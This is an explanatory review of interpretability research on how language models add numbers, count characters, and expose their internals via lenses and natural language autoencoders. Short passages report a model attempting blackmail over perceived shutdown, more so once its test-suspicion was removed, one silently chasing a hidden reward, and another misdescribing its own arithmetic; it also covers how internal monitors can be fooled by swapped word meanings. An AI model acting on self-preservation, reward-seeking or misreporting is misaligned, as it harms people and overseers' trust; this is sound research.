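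Finally, people label the surviving features and merge similar ones into larger boxes. For example, three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts, but only the initial D mattered in an acronym, so the researchers drew them as one. They tried to automate this step, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. How they group features depends partly on the claim they want to illustrate, so they can easily draw a diagram that is tidier than the model. As a safeguard, Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before testing them. In the tests, they suppressed one box in the real model and checked whether the boxes downstream changed as the diagram's arrows indicated.

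Lindsey and colleagues got "satisfying insight" from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from that quarter. Even those examples capture only a small fraction of what the model does. When the method works, an experienced reader can often spot the key steps within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in an hour or two. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes tools that researchers elsewhere can now use to draw the graphs. Neuronpedia hosts replications and extensions by people from five organisations.

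### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

Addition is an unusually good test because researchers can check a feature on every problem of a given kind. Ameisen and colleagues ran Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted where each feature was active. A feature for sums near 92 appears as a diagonal band, and one for a number ending in 6 as evenly spaced stripes. For 36 + 59, the graph has two main routes to the answer, plus one of intermediate precision:

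```
near 36   + near 60    →  sum near 92   ─┐

├─→  95
ends in 6 + ends in 9  →  sum ends in 5 ─┘
```

The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The model doesn't need to carry a 1, because the estimate of 92 already includes the extra ten.

The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" works like an entry in a memorised addition table. There is a mathematical reason why a model needs such entries. A feature's input is a sum of one contribution from each number, say *g*(*a*) + *h*(*b*), and the feature is active if the total is above zero. Suppose a single feature had to detect every pair that adds up to 5. It would have to be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, so *g*(1) + *h*(4) and *g*(2) + *h*(3) would both be positive. Adding them and regrouping gives

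[*g*(1) + *h*(3)] + [*g*(2) + *h*(4)] > 0

so at least one of these brackets is positive, and the feature is also active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. A feature that detects a sum therefore needs an intermediate step that recognises narrower sets of pairs.

To test the graph, the researchers reversed the sign of the "ends in 6" features. Haiku then answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. This doesn't rule out carrying, since 9 + 9 also carries a 1. Better evidence against carrying is that the "sum near 92" features remained mostly intact when the last-digit features were suppressed. With the schoolbook method, losing the last digits should also have disturbed the tens. The results weren't entirely consistent, since reversing "ends in 9" gave 91, not the 92 that adding 6 to 6 would suggest.

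Haiku uses the same table entry in text that contains no written sum. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the feature for that entry helped Haiku predict the year 1995, because each volume's year is 1959 plus its volume number. Replacing it with the feature for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9" changed the prediction to 1998.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got 95, it said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. The graph for its answer in that conversation contained the same estimates and table entries as before. Haiku's explanation is plausible and partly right, since the model does combine the 6 and the 9, but it doesn't accurately describe how the model got the tens. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate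 process.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from the numbers themselves. They gave the language model GPT-J every whole number from 0 to 360 and looked for patterns in the residual stream after the first layer. The activations repeated every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, and for numbers below 100 they also changed steadily with size. A steady rise combined with a repeating circle makes a helix, like a spiral staircase on which ten steps lead back to the same side one floor up. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the activation for a number *a* with one line and four circles:

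helix(*a*) = *C* · [*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

Here *C* is a table of weights that places these nine numbers in the residual stream. They included the circle of 100 partly because it was prominent in the data and partly because people count in base 10.

On a circle, adding numbers means adding angles, as on a clock. For 36 + 59, the four circles give:

| Full turn every | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Total | Meaning |
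|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, or 0° | multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, or 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

The last circle alone would be enough if it were perfectly precise, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it, so a little noise could turn 95 into 94 or 96. The smaller circles can correct such an error.

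A network stores positions on a circle as sines and cosines, so adding them requires a formula such as cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how a one-layer network trained only on clock arithmetic learned to apply these formulas. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J does something similar for ordinary addition. Attention moves the helices for both numbers to the last token, mostly in layers 9 to 14. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

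Researchers tested the helix fit by giving GPT-J a sum with one number changed, then replacing that number's activation with the helix's approximation of the original number's activation. This raised the score of the original answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they used the full original activation. A fit using the same number of directions, chosen to capture the most variance, raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial curve raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the method doesn't produce this result from arbitrary data. The helix did worse than the variance directions on three other tasks, including division by 5, so GPT-J's numbers probably have structure that the helix misses.

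Kantamneni and Tegmark showed that certain layers receive the helices for *a* and *b* and produce one for *a* + *b*. The main gap is that they couldn't isolate the method the neurons use to do this. The helix for the sum also had less influence in Llama3.1-8B than in GPT-J or Pythia-6.9B, the other models they studied.

### Whether the two accounts compete

The helix and Haiku's graph describe much of the same information in the models, although *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) sorts research on arithmetic into one camp that sees an algorithm such as the clock and another that sees a "bag of heuristics". For example, "ends in 5" is a position on the circle of 10, and "near 92" is a stretch of the line or the circle of 100. *Close enough?* (2026) summarises earlier work that found the same split, with slow waves representing the size of the answer and fast ones representing remainders.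 Ameisen and colleagues regard their account and the helix as complementary, although Haiku also has features for numbers that start with certain digits, which the circles don't describe well.

The two accounts differ on how two numbers become a sum. A rotation applies the same rule to every pair, while an addition table has a separate entry for each pair of last digits. Neither study establishes which is right. The table entries come from the transcoder, which was trained to favor rarely active features and so might have split a smooth rotation into separate entries. The rotation is a conjecture about a step that nobody isolated in GPT-J.

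The models may also differ. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that networks trained from scratch on addition can solve it in several ways, depending partly on the method that adjusts their weights. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found both levels of description useful for a single model. To find the month six months after August, Llama-3.1-8B first computes an ordinary sum, 8 + 6 = 14, and then converts it to February. The study traced the addition to 28 neurons that write to circles of particular periods. Running both kinds of analysis on the same model seems more likely to settle the question than comparing Haiku with GPT-J.

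### A curve cut into ten pieces

In text with a fixed line width, a model has to use tokens alone to predict where each line will end. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Haiku does this. In one prompt, the lines are at most 50 characters wide and the last one has reached 42. The next word is "aluminum", which needs nine characters including the space, so Haiku starts a new line. When the next word is "tin" instead, Haiku continues on the same line.

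In an attribution graph, features for the current character count and the line width lead to features for the characters remaining, which combine with features for the next word. The researchers found ten features for the character count. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and the ranges widened as the count rose.

Two or three of these features were active at a time, so Gurnee and colleagues suspected that the dictionary was dividing something continuous into separate features. They averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages lie along a twisting curve, with six dimensions capturing 95% of the variance. Researchers call such a curve or surface a manifold. A linear probe alone would not have revealed the curve, because it could predict the count very accurately (*R*² = 0.985), which might suggest that the model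 stores the count along a straight line.

The curve helps the model to compare two counts. Suppose each character turns a dial by 2°, so that 42 characters point to 84° and a width of 50 points to 100°. An attention head turns the count by a further 22° and measures how well the two directions match:

match = cos(2° × (*r* − 11)), where *r* is the number of characters remaining

The match is greatest when 11 characters remain, whatever the line width. If the model stored each count along a line, the head could only multiply them, and the product would have no peak near the end of a line. This head gives the same result for 5 and 17 remaining characters, so one head isn't enough. A real head in Haiku also distinguishes these two distances poorly, and other heads with different offsets make up for it.

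When the researchers replaced the part of the activation that lies in these six dimensions with the average for another count, Haiku changed where it broke the line. In records of changes to computer code, the characters "@@" can mark a new place to start counting, and some of the counting heads attend to them. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum prompt, without changing the line's length, disrupted Haiku's prediction of a new line. Most of the 180 character pairs the researchers tried had only a moderate effect. The explanation let them predict the mistake caused by "@@", but they made that prediction by examining where the heads attend in other text, so the result supports the account of which heads count characters more than it supports the curve.

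### What researchers look for with boxes and with curves

Gurnee and colleagues regard the ten features and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing, but the curve gives a reader less to follow. A single rotation describes all the interactions between the count features and the line-width features, whereas someone reading the boxes has to trace each interaction separately. They call this extra work a "complexity tax". Readers who see only boxes also tend to ask what distinguishes the 35–55 feature from the 45–65 one, as if they were separate concepts. Seeing a curve leads them to ask instead what quantity changes along it and which parts of the model move it.

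The researchers began with probes but made little progress, because they didn't know that Haiku represents the character count separately from the line width, or that it stores the width only at the ends of lines. They learned both facts from the features. Dozens of features still seemed only vaguely related to line breaks until the researchers tested them on text wrapped at known widths.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found curves and surfaces for days, ages, temperatures and colours in Llama3.1-8B. When they moved an activation gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the model's output changed smoothly. In principle, a dictionary can represent such a shape with a few features that are all active along its whole length, or with many that each cover a short stretch. The dictionaries they examined mixed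 the two and had many redundant features, so the shape was hard to recognise from any single feature.

Bhalla and colleagues think this explains several failures of sparse autoencoders. For example, two dictionaries trained on the same activations could divide one curve at different places and so share few features. That may explain some of the differences Paulo and Belrose found, though their feature for Supreme Court citations doesn't look like part of a curve.

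Curves also share a limitation of TCAV, because someone usually has to choose the quantity first. Bhalla and colleagues found the curve for temperature by writing sentences that differed mainly in temperature. This is easy for temperatures and character counts, but nobody has a scale for measuring refusal, and Pierucci and colleagues note that there is no accepted theory of what shape concepts take in a language model. Boxes don't require a scale, but their labels are harder to check without one. Even in arithmetic, Ameisen and colleagues at first mistook the "6 plus 9" feature for one that detects any sum ending in 5, and corrected the label only by testing the feature on the full set of sums. They worry about how many such mistakes they make with dozens of slightly different features for refusal, where there is no full set of cases to test.

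Bhalla and colleagues try to find shapes without choosing a quantity, by grouping features that tend to be active together or to exclude each other. The method found known shapes and some new ones. They consider it the best option for now, but unreliable, because many features respond to a mixture of things.

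## Reading activations as single words

The features in an attribution graph mean nothing to a reader until someone labels them. But a language model already contains one way of turning activations into words. At its last layer, it multiplies the residual stream by a table called the unembedding, which has a row of weights for every token in the vocabulary. Each product is the score, or logit, of one possible next token. The logit lens applies this step early. A researcher takes the residual stream from a middle layer, skips the remaining layers and sees which tokens score highest:

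logit lens(*h*) = softmax( *U* · norm(*h*) )

Here *h* is the activation, *U* is the unembedding, norm rescales the activation as the model would before its last step, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

The logit lens works well in late layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) tested it on a prompt that the model had to recognize as being about Mars in order to answer "red". In the later layers the lens gave "Mars" and then "red", but in the first 58% of the model it gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The method assumes that a direction means the same thing in every layer. This is roughly true near the end of the model, where the remaining layers add little to the residual stream, but less so in earlier layers.

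The tuned lens, an older fix, trains a correction for each layer so that the readout matches the model's final prediction. On the Mars prompt, it gave "red" starting 38% of the way through the model, and output predictions like this one displaced "Mars". The correction had learned to predict the answer from clues in the activation, which doesn't help someone who wants to know how the model reached that answer.

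### Averaging over a thousand prompts

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Anthropic published in July 2026, is based on what an activation causes. For each number in the residual stream at some layer, a program works out how a tiny increase would change every number at the end of the model, both at the same token and at all later ones. This table of effects is called a Jacobian. The program averages the tables over all the tokens in about 1,000 prompts, which leaves one table, *J*, for each layer:

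*J* = average over prompts, *t* and *t*′ ≥ *t* of [ ∂*z*(*t*′) / ∂*h*(*t*) ]

J-lens(*h*) = softmax( *U* · norm(*J* · *h*) )

Here *h*(*t*) is the residual stream at token *t* in the chosen layer, and *z*(*t*′) is the residual stream at token *t*′ at the end of the model. The logit lens is the special case in which *J* leaves *h*(*t*) unchanged.

A small example shows why the averaging matters. Suppose the residual stream has two numbers, and the unembedding takes the first as the score for "spider" and the second as the score for "eight". But in a middle layer, the model uses the second number to represent spiders. The table shows the effect in four prompts of raising that number by one.

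| Prompt | Effect on "spider" | Effect on "eight" |
|---|---|---|
| A question about the animal's legs | 0 | 2 |
| A story about a web | 3 | 0 |
| A list of household pests | 2 | 0 |
| An article about venom | 3 | 0 |
| **Average** | **2** | **0.5** |

For the activation (0, 1), the logit lens gives "eight". A Jacobian from the first prompt alone would also give "eight", because in that prompt the model uses the spider to work out a number of legs. The average Jacobian gives "spider", the word this activation tends to produce eventually across many contexts.

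Neel Nanda, whom Anthropic invited to review the work, explains in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026) why including later tokens also matters. A model that reads "Michael Jordan" looks up basketball before the text shows whether basketball will be relevant. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next token, but it may well come up later. Versions of the J-lens that include only the current token are only slightly better than the logit lens on the paper's tests.

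Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues compared the three lenses on six kinds of prompt with a known, unspoken intermediate step, such as Mars. The J-lens found the step most reliably on all six, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. It was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token. They consider this an advantage because the tuned lens predicts the output best but reveals the least about the intermediate steps.

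### Where the words start to make sense

Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. In roughly the first third of its layers, the readouts are mostly noise. From about 38% to 92% of the way through, the top words tend to name what the text is about or what the model is computing. In the last few layers, the readouts shift to the next token. When the researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a painting, the middle layers gave "orange" partway through the word "crookedly", and the last layers gave "edly".

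The early noise could mean that the early layers contain nothing the model could put into words, or only that the lens can't read them. To test whether the change at 38% is real, the researchers blended the starting numbers of two country names and put the blend into sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the activation followed the proportions of the blend. From about 38%, it was close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. This measurement doesn't use the J-lens, so the boundary isn't only an artefact of that method. But some of the noise seems to come from the lens. *R-Lens*, a follow-up that changes how the program traces effects backwards through the model, reports clearer words in early layers, including relevant concepts that the J-lens missed.

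### A space made of words

Each token *w* has its own direction at each layer, *v*(*w*), which is its row in the product of *U* and *J*. There are more tokens than numbers in the residual stream, so someone who can use as many of these directions as they like, in positive or negative amounts, may be able to rebuild any activation. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues therefore define the J-space with two restrictions:

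J-space = all sums Σ *c*(*w*) *v*(*w*) with every *c*(*w*) ≥ 0 and at most *k* of them above zero

They usually set *k* to 25 or less and call the choice somewhat arbitrary. An activation's J-space component is the point in the J-space closest to it. This resembles a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, except that its dictionary is the vocabulary and every entry already has a label.

In the layers where readouts make sense, about 25 word directions are typically active beyond what random directions would account for. Together they explain at most 10% of the variance in activations beyond the same random baseline.

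Twenty-five words in a readout represent fewer than 25 separate ideas, because related words tend to appear together. After the model had read only "shark" in a list of animals, the readout included "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". With lists of related words, nearly all 80 appeared in the readout after the model had read only the first few. With unrelated words, the readout included only about six of those already read at any one time, and only one or two in any single layer. The presence of "whale" in a readout therefore often does not mean that the model is representing a whale.

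### Swapping a spider for an ant

A readout could be accurate about what the model might say and still have nothing to do with how it reaches an answer. To test this, the researchers exchanged the amounts of two words in an activation and left the rest alone. If the activation contains *c*(spider) of one direction and *c*(ant) of the other, the new activation is

*h*′ = *h* + [*c*(spider) − *c*(ant)] · [*v*(ant) − *v*(spider)]

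When the prompt is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8, and "spider" appears in the middle layers although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for a six-legged animal in those layers changes the answer to 6. In a test of 50 prompts of this kind, with the new word chosen at random from the same category, the answer changed to match the new word in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

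The model seems to use "spider" before it has the answer, "8". Swapping the animals took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. If the direction for "spider" just contained some of the direction for "8", both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

The researchers also measured concept directions without the J-lens, by averaging activations, and split each direction into its J-space component and the rest. They swapped each part while the model named an item it had chosen, such as a sport, and while it answered two-step questions like the one about legs.

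| What they swapped | New item among the top five outputs | Two-step answer changed to match |
|---|---|---|
| Word directions from the J-lens | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component of the averaged direction | 59% | 61% |
| The rest of the averaged direction | 5% | 28% |
| The rest, with the J-space component held at its original value | 0% | 6% |

The J-space component made up only 6–7% of the variance of the averaged directions in the first task and 10–15% in the second, yet it produced most of the effect. This is the best evidence for the claim that much of the model's reasoning depends on a small, readable part of the activation. The last row is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because holding the J-space component fixed also keeps the original word in place, so the two parts of the activation promote different answers. The result shows that the J-space component has the stronger effect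 when the two parts conflict, but the rest of the activation may still contribute when they agree.

The word "reasoning" in this claim is also too broad. Given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens shows "21", then "42", then "49" at successively later layers of Opus 4.5. It doesn't show how the model gets from 4 and 17 to 21. For similar sums, Haiku 3.5 used rough estimates and a table of last digits. The J-space is therefore more like a record of intermediate results than the arithmetic itself. Nanda similarly describes the J-lens as a way to find a model's variables, not its algorithms.

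In another experiment, the researchers swapped one country, month, animal or number for another in the J-space while the model answered questions that each asked for a different fact about it. The answer changed to match in 42 of 48 trials with countries but in none of 48 with numbers. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that differ from those of the number words. This experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

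### Taking the words away

If the J-space matters mainly for reasoning, the model should still be able to write without it. The researchers removed the ten strongest word directions at every token across a band of layers. They kept any word among the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the removal wouldn't simply stop it from saying its answer. The model still wrote fluently, and its scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions, judging sentiment and copying answers out of a passage hardly changed. But its accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero when they used the widest band. It also did worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5 at summarising, translating and writing sonnets. Its performance on maths problems dropped much less when it could write out its steps, presumably because the written text held the intermediate results.

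Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues describe the unaffected tasks as automatic and the others as flexible. Multiple-choice knowledge questions survived the ablation but open trivia questions did not, although both require recalling facts. The researchers acknowledge that they can't yet predict whether a new task will need the J-space, and suggest using the ablation to define which tasks are automatic. The finding that automatic tasks survive ablation would then be true by definition.

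Experiments that change only the task avoid this circularity. In one, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the model's activations as it read a Spanish passage. The model then said that the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in that language, but when asked to continue the passage, it wrote in Spanish. An experiment on Sonnet 4.5 gave a similar result for the character count, which Haiku 3.5 represents along a curve. When the model only had to break lines at the right width, no numbers appeared in the readout, and changing counts in the forties to the sixties didn't affect the line break. When it had to state the count, numbers appeared and the same change moved its answer from 46 to 65. The model evidently has the count in both cases, so a word's absence from the readout doesn't show that the model lacks the information.

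The title's "global workspace" comes from a theory of the brain in which many specialised processes share a small store of information. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who developed the theory, compare the brain's workspace with the language model's in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). They find many parallels in function, such as limited capacity and the use of one representation for many purposes, and take these as evidence about machine consciousness, whereas the original study takes no position on subjective experience. They also note differences. The brain's workspace relies on loops that keep information active, while a language model processes each token in a single pass through its layers.

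The neuroscientists proposed further tests of function, and Anthropic's researchers ran a version of one. The model read a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower. In one task it had to name the country described, and in another it had to name any other country. Removing the direction for "France" from the early part of the readable layers barely affected the first task, but made the model about five times as likely to say "France" in the second. This increase is hard to explain if the direction only makes the model more likely to say the word.

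### How the vocabulary limits the readout

The J-lens picks out directions that affect what the model says. In the same commentary, Patrick Butlin and colleagues at Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could have moral status, point out that we should expect such directions to have unusually large effects inside the model, whatever else they have in common. Their influence alone is therefore weak evidence that they belong to a single workspace. Butlin and colleagues accept that the model has a privileged set of representations, but think it may be a collection of separate mechanisms. However, the way the directions are chosen doesn't explain the spider result. We might expect a direction chosen because it makes the model say "ant" to produce "ant", but it produced "6".

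The vocabulary also determines which concepts can appear. "Dog", "DOG" and "chien" may each have a direction, while "sheepdog" may have none because it takes more than one token. In a test where a model discovers an executive's affair and could use it for blackmail, the J-lens showed "black", and a reader had to guess the rest. For a question that depends on photosynthesis, its closest output was "phot".

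Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues tried to fix this with a "template lens". For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude wrote passages that stop just before the word would appear, and the researchers averaged the model's activations at the end of those passages. They then adjusted for what the averages had in common, which gave each word a direction regardless of how many tokens it has. This lens found "blackmail" and "photosynthesis", and did about equally well for words of one to four tokens. But like the tuned lens, it sometimes skips intermediate steps and shows the answer, and someone has to choose the words in advance. A version that takes more compute trains other models to propose short phrases, which makes it similar to natural language autoencoders, the subject of the next section.

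Another problem is that the readout is a list without grammar, even with longer entries. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from a model computing how many legs a spider has or from one processing text about eight legless spiders.

Most of what the model represents doesn't appear on the list. When the researchers compared the J-space with the features of sparse autoencoders, excluding features that simply produce the next token, at most about 15% of the features at any layer lined up with a few word directions. The others mostly seemed to concern syntax and bookkeeping, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation. This fits the idea that the J-space holds the more abstract content, but any abstract features without a single-token name would also fall outside it.

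### Reading a story into a list

Readers tend to infer connections between striking words in a list. In the blackmail test, the words included "leverage", "threat", "survival" and "fake" before the model had written anything. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues interpret these as signs that the model noticed an opportunity, saw its shutdown as a danger and suspected a test. To check whether it suspected a test, they removed "fake", "fictional" and similar words from the activations. The share of responses in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and the number in which it attempted blackmail rose from none to 13 of 180.

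Nanda finds the words themselves persuasive but is less sure about the ablation. Removing the direction for "test" may simply stop the model from writing "test", and a model that hasn't written that it is being tested may then behave differently. The experiment would then be better evidence about the effect of the written words than about any suspicion the model doesn't write down.

Merely mentioning a concept in the prompt put it at the top of the readout in most trials, almost as often as telling the model to concentrate on it, and telling the model not to think about it made little difference. So if "bomb" appears while a model reads a request about bombs, that is almost no evidence of what the model intends. Words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer are more informative, but they can be ambiguous too. When the model failed to keep a forbidden concept out of its activations,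 "damn" often appeared. The researchers tentatively read this as the model noticing its failure, but acknowledge that the instruction alone might have produced the word.

Nanda expects the J-lens to miss important things and produce many false positives. He would use it to suggest explanations of odd behaviour, then test them with other methods. In one case that impressed him, Opus 4.5 ignored search results that an auditor had made up, and the readout at those results contained "fake" and "injection". These words suggested that the model took the results for a prompt injection, an attempt to manipulate it through text it reads. Nanda would not otherwise have thought of that explanation.

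### Other models and a cleaner lens

With two colleagues, Nanda repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a smaller open model, using 25 prompts to compute the Jacobian. They say they replicated the core claims, but the results of individual tests were mixed. The lens worked on prompts in several languages and on misspelled words, and swapping words had a weak effect on what the model reported. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, perhaps because of mistakes in the replication or because the model was less capable. On two-step questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy, with pairs such as France and Paris whose directions are closely related. Either way, the strongest result on Claude hasn't yet been clearly reproduced on a model that outsiders can inspect.

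*J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* reports that the logit lens did better than the J-lens on GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, even on a task where the theory favours the J-lens. Using 150 text sequences instead of 30 didn't help. One of its measures was how highly each lens ranked the correct answer, which is similar to the next-token test where the J-lens also did worse on Claude. The result may therefore be due as much to the measure as to the lens, or GPT-2 may be too small to have much of a J-space.

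In the October 2026 *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey describe an improved version called the J++ lens. The original gives every token in the sample equal weight, even though some have very noisy effects. The new version groups similar activations, computes a Jacobian for each group and combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly discard groups that give poor readouts. It also adopts the change from *R-Lens* and filters out words that seem spurious. It still produces one table per layer, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that it finds intermediate steps more reliably than either earlier lens.

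Discarding poor readouts and spurious words makes the list easier to read but can also remove real information, as penalising noise can in a synthetic picture. Some of the original lens's top words made no sense to the researchers, who couldn't tell whether they were noise or content they had failed to recognise. In Qwen, Nanda and his colleagues kept seeing Chinese tokens that mean "what does this mean" in readouts of English text. These tokens, which could easily be mistaken for junk, appeared mostly on ambiguous text, such as crossword clues and lines of verse. When the researchers steered the model away from them, it identified puns and rhymes less often. They call the finding preliminary because strong steering can also damage a model in other ways.

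## Reading activations as paragraphs

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in sentences. Sentences have grammar, so they can express how a spider and the number eight are related, which a list of words can't. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic and published it in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt had proposed something similar in 2023, and Slava Chalnev independently arrived at nearly the same design.

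An NLA consists of two language models, both adapted from the model under study. The verbalizer reads one activation and writes a few short passages about it. The reconstructor predicts the activation from that text alone. The pair works like a sparse autoencoder, with English text in place of the list of active features.

### Scoring a description by what it rebuilds

For an activation *h* and a description *z* that the verbalizer writes from it, training tries to reduce the loss

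*L* = E[ ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖² ]

where *R*(*z*) is the reconstructor's attempt to rebuild *h*. Researchers usually report the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − *L* / E[ ‖*h* − *h̄*‖² ]

Here *h̄* is the average activation. An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average, and an FVE of 1 means it is perfect.

The star-shaped directions for cats, cars and boats illustrate what this score measures. If the three are equally common, their average is (0, 0), and guessing that average gives an error of 1.

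| Description of a cat | Description of a car | Description of a boat | FVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| "animal" | "vehicle" | "vehicle" | 0.5 |
| "cat" | "car" | "boat" | 1 |
| "cat" | "boat" | "car" | 1 |

In the first row, the reconstructor's best response to "vehicle" is the point halfway between car and boat, which has a squared error of 0.75 for each. In the last row, two of the three descriptions are false, but the score is perfect because the reconstructor has learned the swap. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) proves more generally that if someone consistently changes which words carry which meanings and the reconstructor undoes the change, every reconstruction score stays the same. So even when FVE is high, a person who takes the words at face value may learn nothing true.

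The loss also doesn't require readable text. In early experiments, some verbalizers began producing garbled text while their FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevent this in two ways. Before the main training, they give Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text that stop at a random point and ask it to write what a language model would be "thinking about" there. They then train the verbalizer to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to recover the activations from the summaries. This warm start gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

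In the main training, reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that the reconstructor can use, while the reconstructor learns from the new descriptions. A penalty grows as the verbalizer's word choices drift from what it learned in the warm start. The NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

The readable style thus comes from summaries that Claude wrote without seeing any activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that their prompt for these summaries "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases.

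### A rabbit becomes a mouse

Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku 3.5 considers possible rhymes before it starts writing a line of verse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in Opus 4.6. They gave it a line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", and Opus continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The NLA's description of the activation at the line break, before Opus had started writing this line, mentioned a rabbit several times.

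To test whether the description had identified a plan, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the researchers added the difference to the model's own activation at the line break:

Δ = *R*(edited description) − *R*(original description)

*h* → *h* + α‖*h*‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

When the strength α was high enough, "rabbit" disappeared and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". The steering worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on Haiku 3.5 with an NLA trained at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning.

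This is decent evidence that the activation at the line break affects the rhyme, but adding a direction built from the word "mouse" might simply make the model more likely to write "mouse". A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the descriptions and steered with the difference, odd answers became much more common, although the edit didn't mention odd numbers.

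Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the NLA captured what the model believed about the reward. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and they couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* also points out that a representation of the task's instructions could respond to the same steering, so the experiment doesn't establish that the activation contains a belief.

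### Replies in Russian

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation that ended with a reply in Russian, the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the user mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue. Opus still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". In five such conversations, each with a different reply language, the descriptions mentioned that language long before the reply began and rarely mentioned other foreign languages.

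The model seemed to focus heavily on the user's "real" native language, so the researchers suspected a fault in its training data. They found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response was still in the original language. A model trained on such examples could learn to look for signs that an English-speaking user is really Russian.

The discovery is useful even if some sentences in the descriptions were false, because the researchers confirmed it by looking at the data. But they might not have needed an NLA. For *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on NLAs, described the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. Opus 4.1 guessed the faulty data first in nine of ten attempts. Opus 4.5 did so in three of ten, and included it among its first three guesses in six.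 However, a list of guesses doesn't show which one to pursue, whereas the early mentions of Russian gave the original researchers a reason to look at the data.

### Right about the theme, wrong about the details

The rabbit description also quoted a line about "wearing my white jacket", which is not in the prompt. Researchers call such inventions confabulations. To measure them, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Opus 4.6 on ordinary text, then had Haiku 4.5 split each description into claims and check them against the text. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) cites their results as 64% correct for claims about themes, 28% for claims about named people or things, and 24% for specific details. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a real collection of such records that the passage never mentions.

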